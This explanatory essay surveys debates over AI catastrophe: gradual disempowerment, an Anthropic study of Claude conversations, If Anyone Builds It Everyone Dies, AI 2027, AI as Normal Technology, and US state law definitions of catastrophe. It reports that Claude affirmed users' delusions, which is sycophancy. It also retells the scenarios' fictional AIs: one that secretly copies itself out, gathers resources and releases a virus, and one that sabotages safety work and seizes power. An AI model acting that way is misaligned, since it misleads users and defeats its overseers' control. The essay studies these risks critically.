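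Kulveit answered that people may keep formal power but lose real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has a large say in the taxes and can no longer spend the money. The state enforces property rights and redistribution, and it is one of the institutions that might stop serving people. Someone who lives entirely on investments may have no other source of income if they lose them, unlike a worker, who can earn more after losing her savings.

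A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. On this reading, later monarchs gave way because they had seen what happened to the others, which sounds more like an AI takeover than a gradual drift. Kulveit's example shows that a title can survive long after the power behind it has gone, but it is poor evidence that the power is lost peacefully.

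Proponents of the argument also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. But the same restrictions would apply to most AI systems, so Davidson expected wealth to concentrate among the people who did have access. He considered this a serious danger, but not the disempowerment of all humanity.

### What aligned AI is aligned to

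Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding all the power. After spending a couple of days on the paper, he made a rough guess that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up signing whatever the systems give them. If they serve the president personally, the country may become a dictatorship. In either case the AI does what its developer or owner wants, which is what many people mean by alignment. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals.

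He also doubted that AI could stay only slightly misaligned for long, because companies could have millions of AIs, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, research the problem for years. Those AIs would probably solve it unless they were sabotaging the work, which would be the older scenario in which AI seeks power.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view, a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and take warnings as insults. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that devote more than 99 percent of the value they create to the systems' own worthless ends. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

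Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means that AI ensures that humanity as a whole does well, then alignment prevents disempowerment almost by definition. If it means only that AI does what its buyer wants, the buyers still have to compete, and the argument still holds. Davidson's other outcome, in which a small elite keeps control, would still leave billions of people disempowered.

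### Whether it would be existential

Losing control might not be an existential catastrophe, or even bad. Davidson thinks that not handing decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent machines.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI but may still live well. Under absolute disempowerment, as quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Absolute disempowerment is much easier to recognize as a catastrophe, and good advisers would be more likely to warn of it in time. Relative disempowerment counts as existential only if it permanently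 destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good future may well say that it does, while someone who cares only about how happy people are may not.

A slow process also leaves time to react. Davidson suggested putting off most work on the problem until it starts to appear, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. That is sensible only if measurements can show when the problem has started and people can still do something about it by then.

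### Attempts to measure disempowerment

The amount of AI that people use is a poor measure of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that a programmer who has AI write all of her code hasn't necessarily lost power and may be able to build more of what she wants. The post suggests testing the people who are supposed to oversee AI by sending them decisions they should reject. An official who approves 19 out of 20 of these planted mistakes is only a rubber stamp. A commenter warned that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect, and that they miss institutional problems, such as a manager who sees a fault but ignores it for fear of liability.

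The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when the study came out, and their coauthors include Douglas and Duvenaud. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated this risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

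Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being stalked or had a divine mission. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

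The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report regret. The grading was fairly loose. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, evenly spread random ratings would do so 62.5 percent of the time.

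In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possible explanation is that as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people rated it for those, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. A company that trains its AI on such ratings may therefore teach it to mislead people, which is a problem for anyone who expects the market to supply truthful advisers.

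Even so, the study measures something different from what Kulveit and colleagues described. Its definition counts a prisoner as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values, so a population with no influence over its government could get a perfect score. The researchers connect the two ideas through teams of people and AI, which may outcompete people working alone. If the work of those teams reflects human values poorly, the economy could drift away from what people want even before AI replaces anyone.

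*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for someone who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified form, it is

$$D = V_{\text{alone}} - E[V_{\text{advised}}]$$

The first term is what the person could have achieved without an adviser, and the second is what she can expect to achieve after relying on one, both judged by her original goals. If she could have reached 60 alone but can now expect only 50, her disempowerment is 10. If good advice has raised her prospects to 75, her disempowerment is −15. In this model, a person can lose power while her goals stay the same, because she becomes less able to get what she wants by her own choices. The model leaves out advice that changes her goals, which is a large part of the worry about culture. It also relies on a quantity nobody can observe, which is how the same person would have done alone.

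The most developed proposal for whole institutions comes from the research organization RAND. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) count decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A coalition is minimal if removing any single member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

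On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If an AI system takes one seat, people still hold four of the five seats, but only four of the ten coalitions consist entirely of people. With two AI members, only one all-human coalition remains, and with three there are none and the AI members have a majority. Whether the first replacement matters depends on how the AI member votes, since an AI that always follows one human member's instructions gives that person a second vote.

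AI can also gain influence without taking a seat, by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux include this among their ways of losing agency, and counting seats alone would miss it. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be a dictator and his generals or a group of machines, so the model also covers the concentration of power that Davidson considers more likely.

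They recommend that organizations regularly check whether they could return decisions to people, and keep the staff and knowledge needed to do so. For example, a tax office might switch off its AI systems for a week each year to see whether its employees could do the work without them. If one year they couldn't, the office would at least know roughly when it had lost that ability.

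## A book of certain doom, a dated scenario and the case for normal technology

Three other works of 2025 gave general readers a much more definite picture of the future than the gradual disempowerment argument does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicted that everyone on Earth would die. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a dated scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expected neither outcome and compared AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades.

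### The argument of the book

Nate Soares is the president of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded. He and Yudkowsky begin their argument with how companies make AI. A modern system's behavior comes from billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the system does well on its tasks. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the system is aiming at. Training on hard tasks also favors systems that keep going despite obstacles, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AI to behave as if it wants things.

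They then argue that a superintelligence will want the wrong things. Evolution favored a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, which helped humans pass on their genes. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which supplies almost no energy. Someone who had watched only our ancestors could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as loosely related to its training, and they think few of the goals it might have would require living humans. It wouldn't need to hate people to kill them, and Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put a skyscraper on top of an ant heap without wishing to kill the ants.

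They think people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence as surely as the best human chess player loses to a modern program, and that there would be no second attempt. Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the lack of a second attempt with the book's comparison to space missions. A space agency that loses a probe can build another for a few hundred million dollars, but nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence. Tests on weaker systems wouldn't show that a superintelligence is safe, because the weaker systems could not have taken over even if they had tried.

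Yudkowsky and Soares say, without a "probably", that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, a condition the book's title leaves out. They defend this confidence by separating easy predictions from hard ones. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the "one easy call" about superhuman AI. They want all countries to stop building it.

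Much of the book consists of stories. One parable, meant to make human values look less inevitable, describes intelligent birds that care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest and find it hard to imagine a clever creature that doesn't. The middle of the book follows Sable, a fictional AI that a company sets to work on hard mathematics. Sable secretly copies itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered virus, which leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable as one example of how an AI that starts with no body and no money could win, and don't claim that events would follow this course.

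### Why they refused softer language

Soares had explained the bluntness before the book came out, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites them to treat the belief as shameful. He described a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much bigger worry.

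Soares's main example was SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger at all. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that politicians could sense the mismatch. He admitted that he and his friend had each read the veto as support for what they already believed.

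He saw better evidence in the praise the book received before publication. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that some prominent people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but nobody sent a gentler version to a similar group for comparison. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, noted on his blog Astral Codex Ten that moderates and MIRI both say what they honestly believe and also happen to think their own approach is better publicity. A message about death might also make people stop listening, which experiments could test.

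### What reviewers objected to

In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they don't fully explain. She has pressed them especially on continuity, arguing that if AI improves step by step, researchers will study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, in a world that has already changed a great deal. She thinks the case for doom may be plausible without a radical jump, but she can't see how it would be certain. Christiano raised the same objection to Yudkowsky long ago, and Collier applies it to the book's confidence.

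Lawfare, a website on law and national security, made a similar complaint. It listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the argument relies on analogies and stories instead of testable predictions. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but that doesn't make their objection wrong. In *Book Review*, Transformer's reviewer wanted a book that would jolt the world into action but judged that this one wouldn't.

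The authors, who also posted long answers to common objections online, reply to the point about continuity that however smoothly AI improves, there must be a first system that could kill everyone, and people will have to trust it without having tested one like it. This shows that a risky first time will come, but not that what researchers learn from slightly weaker systems will be useless. The title's claim about "everyone" depends on those lessons being useless.

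Some readers defended the title without sharing its certainty. The post *The title is reasonable* argues that the book's title states what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that it is probably true, and that their confidence makes sense given what they know. Another defender, about as pessimistic as they are, thought a nonexpert would be mistaken to become equally pessimistic from this one short book. That is a sensible standard for readers, but an odd one to apply to a book whose title states its conclusion as certain.

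### An audience at Harvard

Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin tried to measure the effect of the message on March 11, 2026, when Soares spoke about the book at Harvard. Soares talked for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees were given the same anonymous survey before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 completed it both times.

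The main question was how likely AI would be to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 are the midpoints of two neighboring ones. A few people moving up one range could be enough to produce that rise. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer.

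People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it may mean nothing. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts benefited more from the counterarguments. People also became more confident in their estimates, and the newcomers' confidence rose most.

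Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent, a net gain of two people. It had little room to rise because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73 to 85 percent.

The study had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have surveyed a similar audience before and after a lecture on another subject, or randomly assigned some people to answer only once. Without such a comparison, they can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a room where a speaker has just made his opinion clear. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. Soares was also the speaker, and he cowrote both the book and the study. The pattern among newcomers is still interesting, but nobody surveyed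 them again a month later to see whether it lasted.

### How the authors built AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. He and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

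In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, described how the team used forecasts in the story. They estimated early on how much computing power companies would have and put those numbers almost directly into the text. For the AI's goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how soon superintelligence would follow, came later and mostly explained dates already in the story. Moving everything to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting.

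In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has nearly automated coding by early 2027. China steals its model, which tightens the race. An intelligence explosion follows, and by December OpenBrain's AI systems far exceed the best humans at every mental task. Meanwhile, researchers see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety work, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design, and humans keep control. In the other, AI comes to run both the American and Chinese economies, builds enough robots and factories to survive without people, and releases a biological weapon.

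Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027. Life seems mostly fine for the next two years, although people have already lost. Readers are most likely to remember the killing of all humans, but Lifland gives that less than a 50 percent chance even if a misaligned AI takes over, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources.

The authors said they were trying to predict the future accurately, not recommend the one they described. They wanted to give others a concrete scenario to dispute, and offered prizes for rival ones. Lifland added that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. Theirs drew more attention than he had expected, though he was disappointed by how few good alternatives people wrote. Vice President J. D. Vance read it. When an interviewer asked him soon afterwards whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out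 of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares thought this showed Vance was engaging with the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought it showed he was committed to the race.

### What happened to the dates

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at nearly everything. This doesn't mean they thought it would probably happen by then, since the most likely year can have only a fifth of the probability, with most of the rest spread over later years. Many readers missed this distinction, partly because the title names a single year.

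The authors have since moved their dates later and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's estimate for automated coding forward by more than a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change in November. The table gives Kokotajlo's estimates. "Automated coding" means that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code, and "superhuman AI researcher" applies roughly the same test to its whole research staff.

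| When he made the estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that matches top experts at nearly everything | 50% by 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | The same | 50% by 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coding | 50% by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | 50% by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

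The November change came mostly from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and since one report shifted the forecast this far, another could reverse the shift.

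The scenario's numbers have mostly held up well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. MIT Technology Review's own check, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), found the forecasts largely right about AI companies' revenue, data center spending, power use, coding and hacking. In 2025, the forecasting group FutureSearch predicted slower progress and found the story far-fetched, but a year later it wrote that many of the details seemed "scarily close" to reality. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected less progress than occurred.

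The story has been much less accurate about society. MIT Technology Review found that the social, economic and regulatory forecasts had missed badly. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but by August it apparently had not done so. The authors said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The story's most important claims, about what goals AI would have and whether it would seize power, are still untested. Its accurate figures for data centers are a reason to take the authors seriously as forecasters of AI progress, but only weak evidence about the ending.

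### Why a detailed story is less likely

Every detail added to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. Suppose a reader gives a 50 percent chance that AI automates coding in 2027. If that happens, she gives a 40 percent chance that China steals the leading model. Given both, she thinks it 50 percent likely that superintelligence follows within a year, and given all that, 60 percent likely that officials vote to keep racing. For the particular goals that the AI has in *AI 2027*, Lifland recalled a figure of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, so she uses 15. The probability of the whole sequence is

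$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.009$$

or just under 1 percent. If the theft and the exact goals make no difference to the other steps, leaving them out gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. The outline is then about 17 times as likely as the detailed version.

People often find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of the ways a break could come about. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. The theft of OpenBrain's model has the same effect on a reader, because it explains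 why nobody dares to slow down.

Leaving out every unlikely event would also mislead. Lifland pointed out that if something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. But over five years, the chance of at least one such event is $1 - 0.97^{60}$, or about 84 percent. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though almost any surprise the writer picks will be wrong. He thought *AI 2027* probably had too few.

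*AI 2027* has no hopeful ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months, because its writers tried for a while and couldn't make the international politics believable. In an abstract argument, a writer may say "countries agree to slow down" without noticing how much has to go right first. Writing a scenario is useful for finding such gaps, because the writer has to fill in the details, and for making predictions that others can grade. But a scenario is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be unless the reader asks which details the ending needs. Without the biological weapon, for example, people in *AI 2027* would still lose control over the future.

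The book's argument is also a chain of steps. A reader who gives each of five steps a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, ends up with a 59 percent chance of all five. That would be an appalling risk, and reason enough for someone to want a worldwide ban, but it isn't the certainty in the title. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that many routes lead to the same end, so blocking one step in the Sable story would save nobody. That is a good reply to doubts about the details of Sable's escape, but it doesn't help with steps that every route shares, such as AI ending up with goals that are bad for humans.

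### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan, who had coauthored a critique of the extinction statement the day it appeared, published the essay with Kapoor in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow work of reorganizing society around those products. They compare AI to the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers.

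Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow AI further wherever mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Such failures make hospitals slow to trust the next tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence easily becomes power. They expect many people's jobs to turn into supervising AI with the help of audits, limits on access and automatic shutoffs.

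On policy, they prefer resilience to prevention, which here means trying to keep powerful AI under the control of a few trusted organizations. They argue that prevention is hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it leaves everyone dependent on those organizations. If 20 groups could build a dangerous system and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them obey is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. Resilience means limiting the damage a failure does. An AI asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether a criminal will use it for fraud, but an email provider can detect the suspicious link and block the message. Better cybersecurity, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

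This advice is sound for any failure that people survive, but it offers little protection against the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the first failure kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind as speculative and worry that drastic measures against it would concentrate power and weaken society's other defenses. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends more on whether people could recover from a failure than on how fast AI improves.

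The essay's title suggests a broader claim than its authors have defended. They soon explained that "normal" didn't mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025 they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it in the near future, that alignment was unsolved, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They disagreed about whether strong AGI was near.

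The events of 2026 only partly fit the essay. MIT Technology Review's finding that AI's abilities kept up with *AI 2027* while its effects on society did not is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But METR's estimate suggests that AI has spread very quickly within AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of what slows adoption can explain this, because programmers can test code within minutes, a mistake rarely kills anyone, and the firm that builds the tool is also its first customer.

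An AI company could therefore automate its research while hospitals and courts were still testing AI. The essay's strongest reply is that the resulting system would still have to get its power from an outside world that changes slowly. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China remove that obstacle because they are afraid of falling behind. They set up special zones where robots can build without the usual rules.

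## How laws and company policies put numbers on catastrophe

Legislators who want companies to guard against a catastrophe have to define how large it must be. California did so in September 2025 with SB 53, the successor to a safety bill that its governor had vetoed a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definition, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

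Under all three states' laws, an event is a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A single airliner crash can kill several times that many people. Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires a permanent loss, while these laws also cover disasters from which a state would recover within a few years.

### What each definition covers

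SB 53's definition, which appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a policy database's copy of the law, combines several conditions. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the company's development or use of its model has to "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
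- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that escapes and hurts nobody therefore doesn't meet the definition, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists escape and mass casualties as if either were enough. Deaths and serious injuries count together and the total must exceed 50, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would qualify.

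The law does not count harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, or falls in share prices. If a cyberattack destroyed 200 million dollars of equipment and reduced a company's market value by 5 billion dollars, only the 200 million would count.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same figures, causes and single-incident rule.

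The European Union's AI Act does not put a number on catastrophe. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model.

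The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it counts even if nobody gets hurt.

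Companies that follow the code must also look for other systemic risks, and its examples include concentration of power and damage to public mental health. Under the code, speed and irreversibility help to make a risk systemic, but neither is essential, so a slow harm can qualify.

AI companies had written their own definitions before any of these laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also refers to severe harm, but its September 2025 version gave no figure. The companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

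| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Causes covered | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage | Help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
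| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No number | No number | Four named risks, plus others that a company identifies | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy |
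| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | Misuse of a model, or a model acting on its own | No, but a model must directly cause the harm |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No number | No number | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI | No |

### Where the numbers came from

California's legislative record offers much less explanation for the number 50 than for the three causes. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 casualties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, including lower fines and no independent audits. Halving that number made the bill broader, and that change isn't on the list.

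For the causes, the committee relied on experts the governor had convened after his veto. They recommended focusing on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people already accept from older technology. For example, a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but an AI model might guide that person through making one of them. The same reasoning supports leaving out information that is already easy to find.

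New York took its number, 50, from California under political pressure. The bill its legislature first passed was about "critical harm", which began at 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. Illinois then modeled its law on the other two. The three states therefore agree on 50 mostly because of copying, so their agreement gives little independent support for the number.

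The figures also imply a dollar value for each casualty. Treating 50 casualties as equivalent to 1 billion dollars values each at 20 million dollars, and the earlier threshold of 100 valued each at 10 million. California's two values fall on either side of the roughly 13 million dollars that the US Department of Transportation uses for a prevented death when it weighs the cost of safety rules, though legislators may never have done the calculation. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean at least 2,000 people and 200 billion dollars, its implied value is around 100 million dollars per person.

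On the same reading, OpenAI's thresholds are 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for monetary damage, most likely because the thresholds serve different purposes. California's determine which dangers a large company must assess and write about, while OpenAI's help determine which abilities would lead the company to add safeguards or hold back a model. A company will accept paperwork to address the risk of a much smaller disaster than it would delay a model for. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to set its thresholds high.

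A company can't avoid its duty under California law by setting a higher threshold for itself. A chemical weapon attack that killed 500 people would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands" but would be about ten times California's minimum. If a model could foreseeably help someone carry out such an attack, the company would still have to cover that risk in the safety framework it publishes.

### A thousand incidents of 40 deaths

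Suppose AI systems cause a thousand separate incidents in a year, and each kills 40 people. The total is 40,000 deaths, about as many as occur on American roads in a year, yet no incident passes the 50-casualty test. A single incident that killed 51 people would pass it. If $d_i$ is the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident $i$, the state laws use the first of these tests and not the second:

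$$\max_i d_i > 50 \qquad\qquad \sum_i d_i > 50$$

The wording of SB 53 leaves some doubt about whether "single incident" applies to the deaths or only to the property damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the phrase as applying to both.

Death tolls in real incidents would vary. If they varied randomly around an average of 40, as counts of independent accidents usually do, about 5 percent of incidents, or some 50 of the thousand, would kill more than 50 people and so pass the test. The laws also cover foreseeable risk, and a company whose model had already killed 40 people several times could hardly call 51 deaths unforeseeable. The single-incident rule therefore makes the most difference when people die one or two at a time.

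For example, if 100 million people used an AI medical adviser and each year it gave fatally bad advice to one in 10,000 of them, it would kill 10,000 people a year, but never more than one per incident. The law wouldn't cover these deaths even without the single-incident rule, because bad medical advice is not among the three causes.

Fraud is a better test of the rule by itself, since theft by deception is among the causes the law lists. Suppose an unsupervised AI system cheated a million people out of $5,000 each, for a total loss of $5 billion. This would be a catastrophe under SB 53 if the whole campaign is one incident, but not if each theft is a separate one, and the law doesn't define "incident".

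Insurers have gone to court over the same question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and his insurers disputed whether the two plane crashes were one "occurrence" or two, with about $3.5 billion at stake. Juries decided that they were one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, partly because the policies were worded differently.

Most of the gradual harms in this debate neither meet the incident test nor appear on the list of causes. In its own analysis, the committee warned about lost jobs, inequality, dependence on a few companies' models, and leaders who use AI to suppress dissent, none of which is on the list. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, the final cyberattack would count if an AI system carried it out without supervision, but the years of manipulation and surveillance that made it so destructive would not. Gradual disempowerment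 might never count, because people could lose their influence without any incident, death or loss of property.

The governor's experts justified public disclosure by recalling that tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. A definition like SB 53's would not have counted that harm as a catastrophic risk, because cigarettes kill people one at a time, often decades later.

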